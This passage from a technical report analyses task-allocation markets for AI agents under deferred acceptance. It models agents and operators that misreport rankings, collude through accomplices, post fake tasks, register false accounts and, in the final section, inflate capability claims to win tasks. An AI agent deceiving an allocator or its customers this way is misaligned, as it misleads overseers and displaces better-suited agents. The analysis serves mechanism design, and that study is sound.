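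A market for AI agents is unlikely to have exactly as many agents as tasks, so complete lists are probably not a serious problem in themselves. Short lists may work by creating a similar imbalance. Ashlagi and colleagues point out that the proofs by Immorlica and Mahdian and by Kojima and Pathak need lists short enough to leave many participants unmatched, so a market with equal numbers behaves like a very unbalanced one. Having more agents than tasks has the same effect on incentives without leaving tasks undone.

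An imbalance also has its full effect only when lists are fairly long. In *The Competition for Partners in Matching Markets*, Kanoria, Min and Qian put the threshold at around (log n)² names, or about 48 in a market of 1,000. With shorter lists, a small imbalance leaves both sides doing about equally well.

### How much is a lie worth?

Ranks can exaggerate what is at stake, since an agent's 137th choice out of 1,000 may be worth nearly as much to it as its 7th. Lee (2016), in *Incentive Compatibility of Large Centralized Matching Markets*, therefore measured the gains in utility. In the simplest version of the model, an agent's utility from a task is

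λC + (1 − λ)ζ,

where C is the task's common value to all agents, ζ is its private value to that one agent, and both are between 0 and 1. The tasks' rankings of agents come from a similar sum. The two sides are equal in number and all lists are complete.

Lee proved that in a large market most participants are nearly indifferent between their stable partners, so they have little to gain by lying. In simulated markets of size 26,000, the most a participant could expect to gain was 0.0034 with λ = 1/4, 0.0013 with λ = 1/2 and 0.0004 with λ = 3/4.

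The common values greatly narrow the gap between an agent's best and worst stable partners. They sort both sides, so highly rated agents end up with highly rated tasks and each agent competes mostly with others of similar standing. With purely private values, the gap would be about 1/log n, or 0.1 in a market of 26,000, which is about thirty times the largest of Lee's figures. Ashlagi and colleagues calculate that 1/log n falls below 0.01 only when n reaches about 10^43.

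Lee's theorem doesn't identify the small share of participants it leaves out. *Stable Matching* (Agarwal and Cole, 2022) shows that they are the ones at the bottom of the common ranking. For utilities like the sum above, with n participants on each side, both this share and the spread of everyone else's utilities across stable matchings shrink in proportion to (log n/n)^(1/3). Both are therefore about eight times smaller with a million participants on each side than with a thousand. The result also holds when the two sides differ in size. Short lists need not be assumed either, because Agarwal and Cole found an approximate equilibrium in which nobody makes more than a constant multiple of (log n)² proposals.

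There is less evidence for agents that take several tasks. Agarwal and Cole's bound on the agents' utilities still applies if each agent has the same small number of places, but such agents can sometimes gain by lying even when there is only one stable matching. Lee's extension covers only two kinds of lie, truncation and misreported capacity. In simulations where each firm hired up to eight workers, the largest gain was below 0.014.

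AI agents might pursue gains that people would ignore. An ε-Nash equilibrium predicts honesty only from participants that ignore gains smaller than ε. A hospital that takes part in one match a year has little reason to look for a 0.3 per cent improvement, but an operator whose software enters thousands of matches a day could easily search for lies that yield such a gain and collect it many times over.

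### When agents or tasks agree

The theorems usually assume that participants draw their rankings independently. Tasks might instead rank agents by one common score, such as a general benchmark result. This would violate the assumption, but it would also remove the incentive to misreport rankings.

In any stable matching, the agent with the highest score must have its favourite task. That task ranks the agent first, so if the two weren't matched, each would prefer the other to its assigned partner. Once that pair is removed, the same argument shows that the second agent must have its favourite among the remaining tasks, and so on down the scores, so only one stable matching exists. The list an agent submits doesn't affect which tasks higher-scoring agents get. The agent receives whichever remaining task it listed highest, so it can't do better than to submit its true list. This holds in a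 market of any size and whichever side proposes. It also holds for agents that can take several tasks, as long as each wants the best tasks it can get.

If the agents all rank tasks in the same order, say by payment, the same reasoning applies with the roles reversed, and there is again only one stable matching. An agent that takes only one task then cannot gain by lying if the others are honest. So although agents built on the same model might want the same tasks, their similarity wouldn't by itself make false rankings more profitable.

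The Mallows distribution is a standard way to represent partial agreement between agents' rankings of tasks. It starts from a common order and makes a ranking less likely the more pairs it reverses. A ranking with k reversed pairs has a probability proportional to φ^k, where φ is between 0 and 1. With three tasks and φ = 0.5, an agent has the common order with probability 38 per cent, each order that reverses one pair with probability 19 per cent, and the complete reverse with probability 5 per cent.

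Hoffman, Levy and Mossel (2023), in *Stable Matchings with Correlated Preferences*, proved that the number of stable matchings in this model grows exponentially with the size of the market. But Wang (2026), in *Random Matching Markets with Correlated Preferences*, proved that average ranks are nearly the same in all of these matchings.

A market can have many stable matchings while each agent has only a narrow choice of tasks, because the market breaks up into many small blocks. In some blocks, a few agents and tasks have opposing tastes, like agents A and B in the first example. A market with 100 blocks that each have two stable arrangements has 2^100 stable matchings, yet each agent's choice is only between nearby tasks. Wang showed that, with high probability, an agent's stable partners lie within on the order of log n places of one another.

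Such a market therefore fails the standard of approximate honesty that requires the share of agents with a profitable lie to shrink to zero, because the number of blocks grows with the market. It can meet a standard based on the size of the gain, because the gain from each lie becomes negligible as a fraction of the whole list. That gain could still matter to an operator if neighbouring tasks differ a lot in value, as they would if a few contracts were worth far more than the rest.

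Wang's result holds for any φ below 1, however weak the agreement, but if agreement is weak, the market may need to be enormous. The proof relies on limiting how far any individual ranking moves someone from their place in the common order. With 1,000 on each side, this limit is about 20 places for φ = 0.5. For φ = 0.99 it is nearly 1,400 places, which is no use to an allocator because it exceeds the length of the list.

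Gimbert, Mathieu and Mauras (2019), in *Two-sided matching markets with correlated random preferences*, bound how many places apart a receiver's stable partners are on average, and their bound does not grow with the market. It applies when the receivers' rankings are close to a common order, whatever the proposers' rankings are. In one example, each partner is worth one point more than the next, plus a random error that differs between receivers. If the standard deviation of the error is half a point, a receiver's stable partners are on average within about six places of each other. If it is one point, the bound rises to about 780 places, so the bound is informative only when the receivers agree closely.

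### Small groups of specialists

Gimbert and colleagues also describe a market in which the incentive to misreport does not shrink as the market grows. The market is divided into groups of two agents and two tasks that accept only one another, as might happen if each group's tasks required a particular programming language or security clearance. Everyone's ranking within the group is random. The two agents have different favourite tasks with probability 1/2, and when they do, the probability that both tasks prefer the agent that ranked them second is 1/4. Both possible matchings are therefore stable in an average of one group out of eight, regardless of the number of groups. When the tasks propose, either agent in such a group can gain by truncating its list, so an average of one-eighth of all agents can gain by misreporting.

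Adding agents outside a specialism doesn't help, because none of the tasks in that specialism would accept them. The relevant number is how many suitable agents are free within each specialism, and this can be small throughout a large market if the market is divided into many specialisms.

Real groups would overlap, since some agents can do several kinds of work. Rheingans-Yoo (2024), in *Large random matching markets with localized preference structures can exhibit large cores*, studied markets built like "small-world" networks, in which most links are between neighbours and a few reach further. The scope for manipulation remained substantial even when these markets were large and unbalanced. Nobody seems to have measured whether the preferences of AI agents and their customers have this structure. General-purpose models can do many kinds of work, which should make the groups larger, but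 their operators may add specialised tools, data and permissions that make the groups smaller.

### A few popular agents

The example of Oak and Elm showed that the most popular receivers can have an incentive to lie however large the market is. A few leading models might be in the same position in task-proposing DA. In some human markets, by contrast, demand is spread very widely. *Matching with Couples* (Kojima, Pathak and Roth, 2010) found that in the American match for psychology internships, on average only 0.8 per cent of applicants put the most popular programme first.

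Popularity alone does not let an agent gain by lying. If every task ranks the same agent first, that agent gets its favourite tasks and cannot gain from a false ranking. Oak could gain because Oak and Elm each preferred a student who preferred the other. The equivalent would be two leading agents with opposing strengths, each preferring the tasks that suit its rival better.

Unequal popularity does not increase the average number of stable partners either. Gimbert and colleagues consider markets in which receivers draw their rankings from one common set of popularities. The expected number of stable partners per participant is at most about 1 + log n, close to the figure for random rankings. The risk is concentrated in the few agents that attract many proposals, but those agents might also handle much of the work.

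Extra capacity can reduce this risk. A popular hospital programme has to turn doctors away, but the operator of a popular model may be able to run more copies of it. If the model can take every task that proposes to it, no chain of rejections starts. The risk returns when computing power is scarce, because the operator then has to turn some tasks away.

### Tasks that belong together

The theorems so far assume that every task is separate. A task split among several agents doesn't fit this assumption, because some of its parts may be worthless without the others. The closest model in matching theory is a couple, both doctors, who need jobs in the same city. They rank pairs of jobs, and a stable matching may not exist.

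A small example shows how this can happen. Agents F and G can each take one task. One customer needs a program from F and tests for it from G, and has no use for either alone. A second customer needs an audit and would rather give it to F than to G. F prefers writing the program to doing the audit, and G prefers doing the audit to writing the tests. Each agent would rather take any task it is offered than have none.

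- If F writes the program and G writes the tests, G and the audit's owner would both rather have each other.
- If G does the audit, the first customer withdraws the program. F is then free, and the audit's owner prefers F.
- If F does the audit, G is free. The first customer can then offer F the program, which F prefers, and give G the tests.

Leaving all the work undone isn't stable either, since F is free to do the audit. Deferred acceptance could therefore cycle forever here, and with no stable matching, the question of whether agents should rank honestly in one doesn't arise.

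Kojima and colleagues showed that a large market usually avoids this problem if the number of couples grows slowly enough compared with the market. Under that condition and others like those of the earlier theorems, the probability that a stable matching exists approaches one as the market grows. Their mechanism then finds a stable matching, and honesty is an approximate equilibrium. They also found a stable matching in each of nine years of data from the psychology match, but those markets had an average of 3,010 single applicants and only 19 couples.

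Linked tasks could be far more common among AI agents. The WorkflowOps controller splits every job into several subtasks, so if an allocator matched these separately, almost every task in the market would be part of a group. The theorem about couples gives no guarantee in that case. The allocator could avoid the problem by matching each group as a single job, but then one agent, or one ready-made team, would have to be able to do the whole job.

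### Sharing out the workload

Differences in task size cause a separate difficulty. DA defines each agent's capacity as a number of tasks, as though every task took the same amount of work. One coding job might take minutes and the next a day, so an allocator may want to equalise total work rather than the number of tasks.

Highsmith (2026), in *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design*, studied this problem for human caseworkers in American foster care. Many agencies give the next case to whoever has waited longest, which keeps caseloads equal but ignores workers' preferences. Highsmith proposes a market with artificial money instead. Workers report their preferences, and the mechanism uses these reports to buy each worker probability shares in future tasks. It lowers the budgets of workers who would otherwise get too many tasks and raises the budgets of those who would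 get too few.

Highsmith proved that no mechanism of this kind can be efficient, balanced in the long run and strategy-proof, so workers can sometimes gain by lying. In random markets, though, the probability that a worker can gain more than any fixed amount goes to zero as the market grows. In simulations, the incentive to lie fell quickly with market size when balance meant an equal number of tasks, but not always when it meant an equal workload.

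Highsmith's mechanism is not DA, and its tasks have no rankings of the workers, so the result does not apply directly. But it shows that a small change to a capacity rule can undo a large-market guarantee. An allocator that limits its agents' total computing time rather than their number of tasks should test that limit separately.

### Agents that are good at finding lies

One might expect large-market results to hold for people only because people are bad at strategy. Coles and Shorrer cite some evidence that they are: in laboratory experiments by Featherstone and Mayefsky, people had trouble learning to find profitable lies under DA in markets with five participants on each side. Software, by contrast, could test thousands of preference lists against a simulated market.

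Greater skill at misreporting does not refute Kojima and Pathak's Theorem 1, because its count of receivers that could gain from misreporting already assumes that they know every preference list. But skilled AI agents would find more of the remaining opportunities than hospitals do, so honesty in human markets may be a poor guide to honesty in markets of AI agents.

Skill matters more for results that depend on agents not knowing the others' lists. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, count how many other participants' reports an agent must know before it can lie safely, meaning that the lie might help and can never hurt. Under DA, no lie is safe for an agent that knows nothing about the others. But knowing three reports can be enough if truncation is allowed, or five if it isn't.

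The first example in this report shows that knowing three other participants' rankings can be enough, even in a market of a million. Suppose agents A and B and tasks x and y have the same first and second choices as they did there, ahead of everyone else. If A knows the rankings of B, x and y, it can safely list only x. A and B then each get their first choice, so no proposal from anyone else can change the result, and A doesn't need to know anything about the other participants.

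Hartman and colleagues' figures describe the best case for a liar, and few agents in a large market would be in A's position. But an agent in that position might discover it more easily than a hospital would. If the rankings of agents for each task are based on public test results, anyone can work out much of those rankings. An operator might also predict a rival's preference report by running the same publicly available model with similar instructions, or infer it from earlier assignments if the same agents meet every day.

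Coles and Shorrer proved that the less a receiver minds risk, the more it should truncate its preference list. A hospital that fails to fill a post has a vacancy for a year, but an operator with thousands of assignments a day can treat an occasional idle agent as a minor loss, so it has reason to choose riskier lies.

Theorem 1 also assumes that all other participants are honest. If agents share a model or a planning tool, many of them might find and use the same lie at once. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it counts only the agents that could gain by lying alone.

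## What changes when one owner runs many agents?

The large-market theorems treat every participant as a separate decision-maker that cares only about its own assignment. A company that enters a thousand copies of one model doesn't fit this description if it cares about the total value of the tasks they get, because it is in effect one participant with a thousand places. It can choose all thousand preference reports together, and it will accept a worse task for one copy if another copy gains more.

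Agents act as one participant when they share an objective. Sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient. Suppose a thousand firms each rent a copy of the same model and tell it to get the best tasks for that firm. The copies may reason alike, and may even misreport in the same way, but none has a reason to give up a task for another's benefit unless it puts some common goal ahead of its instructions. Conversely, one company could run agents built on five different models and choose all their reports to raise the company's total payoff. To measure how concentrated its market is, an allocator should therefore count owners.

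### Helping another copy at no cost

Dubins and Freedman proved that no group of proposers can lie so that every member gets a strictly better partner. But an owner that cares only about the total across its agents doesn't need every agent to gain. Suppose one owner runs agents K, L and M, which are on the proposing side and take one task each.

| | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Agent K | v, u, w |
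| Agent L | u, v, w |
| Agent M | u, w, v |
| Task u | K, M, L |
| Task v | L, K, M |
| Task w | any order |

If all three are honest, K proposes to v, while L and M propose to u. Task u keeps M and rejects L. L then displaces K at v, K displaces M at u, and M ends up with w. Every agent gets its second choice. M gained nothing by proposing to u, but its proposal set off the rejections that made K and L lose their favourite tasks.

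If M instead puts w at the top of its list, the three agents propose to three different tasks, and the procedure stops after one round. K and L now get their first choices, and M still gets w. If a first choice is worth 10 to the owner and a second choice 6, the total rises from 18 to 26. The customers are worse off, because u now has the agent it ranks last and v has its second choice instead of its first.

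Huang, in *Cheating by Men in the Gale-Shapley Stable Matching Algorithm* (2006), worked out the general method. A "cabal" is a ring of proposers who each prefer the next one's partner to their own. The "accomplices" are proposers whose proposals would eventually be rejected but would break up the exchange, so they rank those partners below the ones they will end up with anyway. This never hurts any proposer, whether or not it belongs to the group. In Huang's example, with five on each side, two accomplices keep their partners and two other proposers go from their third choices to their first.

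Huang also proved that this is the only way for some proposers to gain without any liar losing. Every such scheme needs at least one accomplice that no scheme of this kind could help, so drawing lots for who benefits can't give every liar a chance to gain. This is an obstacle when the agents have separate owners. *Farsighted Collusion in Stable Marriage Problem* adds that some of Huang's accomplices would do better by refusing to cooperate. A single owner avoids both difficulties because it writes M's list itself. Separate owners might still trade favours if they meet every day with new tasks, because Huang's result concerns one fixed set of rankings.

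In Roth's counterexample, agent C took two tasks and gained by lying, using the same method. If two copies that take one task each replace C, the lie moves one copy from r to q and leaves the other with s, so the second copy is an accomplice. Registering an agent's places as separate single-task agents therefore doesn't restore the guarantee for proposers if one owner still fills in all the lists.

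However, a 2002 theorem by Haluk Ergin, cited in Afacan's *Fictitious Students Creation Incentives in School Choice Problems* (2014), rules out these free favours when the receivers' rankings are "acyclic". For tasks that need one agent each, this means that if one task ranks three agents in an order such as K, M, L, no other task ranks L above K. Tasks u and v break this rule, but tasks that all rank agents by one common score satisfy it.

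### When one copy takes a loss

Even a common score does not protect against an owner willing to sacrifice one copy's assignment. Suppose K and M are the only agents competing for tasks u and v, both agents prefer u, and both tasks rank M above K.

| | Value of u to the owner | Value of v to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Done by K | 10 | 2 |
| Done by M | 6 | 5 |

With honest lists, M gets u and K gets v, for a total of 8. If M lists v first, M gets v and K gets u, for a total of 15. M is worse off by its own ranking, so theorems about what M can gain for itself don't rule out the lie. If the values reflect running costs, the switch may save real resources, but the customer with task u gets an agent it ranked lower.

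An owner of identical agents gains nothing from this lie, because swapping tasks between them leaves the total unchanged. The incentive is greater when the agents differ in their tools, data or running costs.

### When the tasks propose

Proposers need accomplices because they compete with one another, whereas receivers' interests overlap much more. In the first example of DA, A truncated its list and B gained too. Ashlagi and Klijn (2010), in *Manipulability in Matching Markets*, proved that when a group of receivers in a one-to-one market truncate their lists, no other receiver does worse and no proposer does better. They also showed that this result doesn't fully extend to receivers with several places.

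Shen, Tang and Deng (2018), in *Coalition Manipulation of Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, found that a group of receivers can always settle on a set of lies that no subgroup would want to abandon. The resulting matching is unique and at least as good for every member as the alternatives. So under task-proposing DA, agents with different owners could agree on a joint lie without any of them making a sacrifice, and having a common owner mainly makes the lie easier to organise.

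How much the agents could gain by misreporting depends on how far apart the stable matchings are. Bailey and Tovey showed that if participants lie only when they gain from it, every equilibrium produces the receivers' best stable matching, even though the other side proposes. In a market with many more agents than tasks, that matching is almost the same as the honest outcome. This limit doesn't apply to an owner that accepts losses on some copies, because its agents are no longer each pursuing their own best task.

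### How large a share is too large?

In an appendix, Kojima and Pathak give conditions under which coalitions of receivers have little incentive to lie, but their main theorems assume a fixed maximum number of places per participant. An owner treated as one participant violates that assumption if it keeps 10 per cent of all agents as the market grows, because it has 100 places in a market of 1,000 and 10,000 in a market of 100,000. The proof also relies on a participant with q places having at most 2^q sets of partners it could reject. That bound is eight for a college with three places and about 10^301 for an owner with a thousand.

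The rough model of rejection chains, which gave p/(p + F) for a single popular college, applies to an owner too. If the owner's agents together receive a share s of new proposals, and free agents outside its control receive a share f, the chain comes back to the owner with probability

R = s/(s + f).

| Owner's share of agents | R if 30% of proposals find a free outside agent | R if 5% do |
|---|---|---|
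| 0.1% | 0.33% | 2% |
| 1% | 3.2% | 17% |
| 10% | 25% | 67% |
| 30% | 50% | 86% |

The size of the market doesn't appear in the formula, so growth makes an owner harmless only if it shrinks the owner's share. This happens to an owner with ten agents, but not to one that keeps a tenth of the market, which is in much the same position as Oak, the college that attracted a third of all proposals. To keep R below 5 per cent, f must be at least 19 times s. With f at 30 per cent, that limits any one owner to about 1.6 per cent of the agents.

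As before, the model overstates the danger in one way, because not every returning task helps. But it also leaves out the fact that an owner with a thousand agents can start a chain from any of them. The same share, s, matters when one copy lies to step aside for another. If rankings are random, the next agent in line for the abandoned task belongs to the same owner with probability about s, however many agents there are.

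Idle agents protect the market by absorbing rejected tasks, but an owner can tell its own idle agents to refuse them, so in this model an idle agent is not always a free place. A market could have hundreds of idle agents and still be thin if most of them belong to the owner that is lying.

### Owners on both sides of the market

A company that runs agents may also post tasks. It can then use a report from one side of the market to help a participant on the other. *Accomplice Manipulation of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm* (Hosseini, Umar and Vaish, 2020) calls this accomplice manipulation.

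The first example carries over easily to task-proposing deferred acceptance. An agent holds the task it likes least. Its owner, who has also posted a task, moves the agent to the top of the posted task's list.

1. The owner's task proposes to the agent, which prefers it and releases the task it was holding.
2. The released task proposes elsewhere and displaces another task.
3. The displaced task proposes to the agent, which likes it better still and releases the owner's task.
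4. The owner's task goes to the agent it would have had anyway.

The agent has moved from its fourth choice to its second, and the accomplice has lost nothing. The agent's own list was honest throughout, so an allocator that audited only the agents' reports would find nothing wrong.

Hosseini and colleagues simulated random markets with 3 to 40 participants on each side, 1,000 for each size. A given receiver could gain more often through an accomplice that lost nothing than by lying itself. But the receiver could pick its accomplice from the whole other side, while its own lies could only reorder a complete list. A receiver that can also leave tasks out can get its best stable partner by truncating its list at the right point. The 2020 paper proves that the best help from an accomplice that loses nothing can always take a form that produces a stable matching, so such an accomplice can't beat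 a well-chosen truncation. In the example, the agent could have got the same task by refusing its fourth choice. Accomplices that lose nothing matter most when the allocator doesn't let agents refuse tasks.

Lying on both sides of the market at once can achieve more than lying on one. *Two for One & One for All* (Hosseini, Umar and Vaish, 2022) gives an example where neither the receiver nor the accomplice can help the receiver by lying alone, but together they get the receiver its first choice. The best joint lie can produce an unstable matching, so the argument about truncation doesn't apply. In the paper's simulations, such two-sided lies were available more often than one-sided ones. All these markets had random rankings and equal numbers on both sides, the conditions under which stable matchings differ most, so the frequencies would probably be lower in an unbalanced market.

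If many owners did this at once, the market might never settle. *Two-Sided Manipulation Games in Stable Matching Markets* (Hosseini, Lisowski and Pathak, 2025) shows that when many such pairs act without coordination, each switching repeatedly to its best available lie, the process can cycle forever. If accomplices only move receivers up their lists, the process always ends, and the final matching is stable under the true rankings. That is fairly reassuring, but the model assumes that no accomplice accepts a worse partner, and an owner with agents and tasks in the same market has no reason to respect that limit.

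A company that owns many agents could also bypass the matching procedure. Kojima and Pathak discuss colleges and students that agree to match before the main round. Doing so can benefit them under any stable mechanism, but the paper shows that it rarely does in a large market. A company that owns both the agent and the task doesn't need to negotiate such an agreement.

### One agent under several names

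An owner might instead register the same agent several times. Todo and Conitzer (2013) proved in *False-name-proof Matching* that the owner gains nothing by doing this under agent-proposing DA if the agent wants only one task and can't overstate its own qualifications. The result holds even if the fake accounts can claim any qualifications, as long as the owner can take only the task assigned to the real account. It also holds if the owner can take a fake account's task, as long as the fake accounts claim no qualifications that the real agent couldn't. This is because an extra proposer only adds competition, which never helps the existing proposers.

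Neither condition is safe to assume for AI agents. An owner that can use many tasks will keep any that its extra accounts receive, and if the allocator limits the number of tasks per agent, extra accounts let the owner get around the limit. The condition on qualifications fails when the allocator accepts capability reports without checking them.

Under task-proposing DA, the fakes that help an owner are fake tasks. In the first example, agent A holds y but wants x, and agent B holds x but wants y. A's owner can post a fake task that lists only B and is attractive enough for B to rank it below y but above x. When the fake task proposes to B, B drops x, which then proposes to A. A drops y to accept x, and y proposes to B, which drops the fake task. A now has its favourite task, and the fake task is left unassigned, so no one finds out that there was no work to do.

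Afacan studied schools that commit this kind of fraud by inventing students. Under Kojima and Pathak's conditions for a regular market, the share of schools that can gain from it approaches zero as the market grows, provided that the fake students end up unassigned or at the school that invented them. In that case the school could have done at least as well by dropping students from its own list, so the earlier theorem applies.

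The protection disappears if a fake task can occupy a rival agent. Suppose task x ranks agent B first and agent A second, and A's owner posts a fake task that B prefers to x. B takes the fake and x goes to A, a result A could not have got by changing its own list. Afacan notes that any receiver without its favourite partners can gain from fakes of this sort, and adding more participants does not remove the opportunity. A deposit on every posted task would make this version of the fraud expensive, because it works only if the rival is assigned the fake.

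## Why does the guarantee not cover claims about capability?

The theorems about honest ranking assume that the allocator's rankings of the agents are fixed, so they don't cover an agent that changes those rankings through its claims about its capabilities.

Another theorem does cover changes in how tasks rank an agent. Under agent-proposing DA, a higher ranking never hurts an agent that takes one task and can help it. This is a problem for the allocator because it gives such agents a reason to overstate their capabilities.

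### A higher ranking never hurts a proposer

The theorem comes from *A tale of two mechanisms* (Balinski and Sönmez, 1999), a study of university admissions in Turkey. Turkish colleges ranked applicants by test scores, with different colleges using different tests, and the procedure could penalise a student for scoring higher. In an example from Sönmez's *School Matching*, student 1 scores 6 on the test for college 1 and 8 on the test for college 2, while student 2 scores 8 and 6. Student 1 prefers college 1 and student 2 prefers college 2, but the procedure gives each of them their second choice. If student 1 had scored 5 on both tests, both colleges would have ranked student 2 first. Student 2 would then have taken college 2, and student 1 would have got their first choice, college 1.

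The Turkish procedure gives the same result as DA with the colleges proposing, and the example has the same structure as the one with agents A and B. Balinski and Sönmez proved that student-proposing DA is the only stable mechanism that respects improvements, meaning that a student whose scores rise always gets a place at least as good as before.

For agents that take one task each, the proof takes only three steps. It adapts a lemma from *Promoting School Competition Through School Choice* (Hatfield, Kojima and Narita, 2011). Suppose agent i gets task t when its claims are honest. It then raises some of its claims, so that some tasks rank it higher, while the other agents stay in the same order.

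1. If i now lists only t, the old matching is still stable. Agent i already has the only task it lists, so it has no reason to leave. Take any other agent j and any task that j prefers to its own. Because the old matching was stable, that task either found j unacceptable or ranked its holder above j. If the holder is some agent other than i, that comparison hasn't changed. If the holder is i, then i has only moved further ahead of j.
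2. With this one-item list, DA gives i task t. An agent that has a task in one stable matching has one in every stable matching, so DA must give i a task, and t is the only one on its list.
3. Agent-proposing DA is strategy-proof for any fixed rankings of the agents, including the new ones. The truthful list therefore does at least as well as the list with only t, so i gets t or something it likes better.

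An agent that had no task before has nothing to lose, so the result holds for it too.

Step 2 relies on the rural hospitals theorem, by which the same agents have tasks in every stable matching. Agent-proposing DA is at least as good for every agent as any other stable matching, so every agent that has a task in the other matching also has one under DA. The other matching is at least as good for every task, so every task that has an agent under DA also has one in the other matching. Compared with the other matching, DA therefore gives tasks to at least as many agents and agents to at most as many tasks. Within each matching, the number of agents with tasks equals the number of tasks with agents, so these numbers must be the same in both matchings, and the same agents must have tasks in both.

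Hatfield and colleagues also proved the converse. In a stable mechanism, nobody on a given side can gain from a false ranking if and only if nobody on that side can gain by falling in the other side's rankings. Therefore, under any stable mechanism that makes it safe for agents to rank tasks honestly, inflated capability claims sometimes improve an agent's assignment and never worsen it.

*Respect for Improvements and Comparative Statics in Matching Markets* (Kominers, 2024) describes a version of the result for firms with several positions, each with its own ranking of candidates. This version would apply to tasks that need a team with, say, one programmer and one tester, as long as each agent joins only one team. Moving from unacceptable to acceptable also counts as an improvement, so an agent can't end up worse off by claiming to meet an allocator's minimum standard.

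### The lie gets safer as the market grows

The large-market theorems depend on each participant having little influence on the rest of the market. An agent doesn't need that influence to benefit from inflating its capability claims.

Suppose n agents compete for n/2 identical tasks, and each wants one. Their true scores, which might be probabilities of success, are random and uniform between 0 and 1. The allocator ranks the agents by the scores they report. Whichever side proposes, DA gives the tasks to the top half, so the cutoff for getting one is close to 0.5.

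The table gives the chance that an agent with a true score of 0.4 gets a task if all the other agents are honest.

| Number of agents | If it reports 0.4 | If it reports 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 73% |
| 100 | 2% | 98% |
| 1,000 | Less than one in a billion | Almost 100% |

Half of all agents would get no task if they reported honestly, and each of them could get one by claiming a high enough score. This share is the same in markets of any size.

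The lie also becomes more reliable as the market grows, because the cutoff becomes more predictable. Its standard deviation in this example is about 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 with 100 agents and 0.005 with 10,000. More generally, Azevedo and Leshno (2011), in *A Supply and Demand Framework for Two-Sided Matching Markets*, proved that with a fixed number of colleges and under fairly mild conditions, the probability that the cutoffs differ from their large-market limits by more than any given amount falls exponentially with the number of students. An agent in a large market that runs every day can therefore use yesterday's cutoff to decide how much to exaggerate, rather than guessing as it would have to in a small market.

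All the tasks in this example rank the agents by one common score. In such a market, no agent can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the market's size, but half of the agents can gain by misreporting their capabilities.

Comparing cutoffs to prices helps explain the difference. Azevedo and Budish describe how the Wharton business school trains students to use its course-allocation system, in which each student has a budget for buying courses. In its training material, the school tells students, "You cannot influence the clearing price", and concludes that they should state their true preferences. An agent can't influence the cutoff either, but its capability claim works more like a budget than a preference. A student who could choose their own budget would choose a large one, however little they affected prices.

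Azevedo and Budish call a mechanism "manipulable in the large" if even a participant who takes prices as given would want to misreport. DA with unchecked capability reports fits this description. They classify DA as strategy-proof in the large with respect to reports of preferences, which do not include how the other side ranks the participant.

### What inflated claims do to the assignment

Exaggeration does harm only when it moves worse agents ahead of better ones. If every agent added 0.1 to its score, their order would stay the same and the same agents would get the tasks. Subtracting a standard amount from every claim also leaves the order unchanged, so an allocator can't fix the problem that way.

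Suppose a random group of agents claims the maximum score, while the rest are honest. In a large market, the results would be:

| Share claiming the maximum | Mean true score of agents given tasks | Score an honest agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 50% or more | 0.50 | No honest score is enough |

The last column shows why exaggeration could spread. An agent with a true score of 0.6 has no need to lie when everyone else is honest, but it loses its task once a quarter of the others claim the maximum.

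The assignment could become worse than a lottery for a time. If all the agents with true scores below 0.5 claimed the maximum and the rest stayed honest, the worse half would get every task, and the mean true score of the agents assigned tasks would fall to 0.25. The better half would then have a reason to claim the maximum too. Once everyone does, the allocator has to draw lots, and the mean rises to 0.5. If scores are probabilities of success and there are 1,000 agents, the expected number of successful tasks is then 250, compared with 375 under honest claims. No agent would gain by returning to honesty, because any lower claim would leave it without a task.

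The loss may be smaller when tasks differ. If every agent claims the maximum for every task and the allocator breaks ties with a single lottery, every task has the same random ranking of agents. As Azevedo and Leshno note, DA then becomes random serial dictatorship, in which participants choose in turn, in a random order. The agents still have no reason to misstate their preferences, so if they tend to prefer the tasks they do well, the assignment will still reflect some of their abilities, though not the differences between agents that want the same task.

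### Agents that take several tasks

The theorem about proposers doesn't extend to agents that can take several tasks. Hatfield and colleagues proved that no stable mechanism always respects improvements on the side with several places. They write about schools, which want good students and may become more or less popular with them. Here, schools correspond to agents and students to tasks. In their counterexample, agent H can take two tasks and agent J can take one.

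| | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Agent H (two tasks) | design, repair |
| Agent J (one task) | repair, design |
| Design task | J, H |
| Repair task | J, H |

Suppose agents H and J both prefer the repair task to the design task. With honest claims, the repair task ranks J first, so J gets it and H gets the design task. If H exaggerates its skill at repairs so that the repair task ranks it first, the two agents swap tasks. H gets its first choice by misreporting, and J gets its second. Every stable mechanism gives these outcomes, because only one matching is stable under each set of claims.

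H's mistake was to exaggerate about only one task. If it had claimed to be the best at both, it would have got both. An agent ranked first for every task always gets its favourites, however many tasks it takes and whichever side proposes. An agent that can claim more capability than all its rivals on every task can therefore get its ideal assignment. A higher claim can leave an agent worse off only if the agent can't reach the top of every ranking, perhaps because the allocator has some independent evidence or because its rivals also claim the maximum.

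Even then, Hatfield and colleagues' other results limit how often this happens:

- Under any stable mechanism, a higher ranking never reduces the number of tasks an agent gets. An operator that earns the same profit on every task therefore can't lose by exaggerating.
- If all agents rank the tasks in the same order, for example by payment, some stable mechanism always respects improvements.
- Under both agent-proposing and task-proposing DA, an agent can't lose by rising only in the rankings of tasks that it prefers to everything it already has. H got into trouble because it preferred the design task it already had to the repair task.

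They also proved that, under Kojima and Pathak's conditions for a regular and sufficiently thick market, the probability that a given agent could gain by falling in the tasks' rankings goes to zero as the market grows, whichever stable mechanism is used. If no agent is more than a fixed number of times as popular as any other, the probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

The proof turns any such gain into a gain from a false preference report. Kojima and Pathak had already shown that those gains are rare in such markets, because rejection chains seldom return to the participant that started them. Tasks need not have short lists if there is plenty of spare capacity and popularity is not too unequal.

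Azevedo and Leshno's work suggests that raising a claim is similarly safe in a large market. In their analysis, a school that becomes more attractive can replace its least desirable students with better ones if other schools' cutoffs stay the same. But rivals that lose students may lower their cutoffs and compete harder for the students the school wants, as J did when it lost the repair task and turned to the design task. When each school is a tiny part of the market, its rivals' cutoffs hardly move, so it keeps nearly all of the gain.

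That gain depends on what the agent must give up. An agent whose places are full has to drop a task for each one it adds, so it gains little by exaggerating about tasks that are only slightly better than its worst one. It has the strongest reason to exaggerate about the tasks it values most.

These results are encouraging for school reformers because a school that wants to be more popular has a reason to improve its teaching. But an AI agent's operator can raise the agent's ranking just by changing the capability it reports. DA responds to both changes in the same way, so the theorem that shows it rewards real improvement by schools also shows that it rewards false claims about agents.

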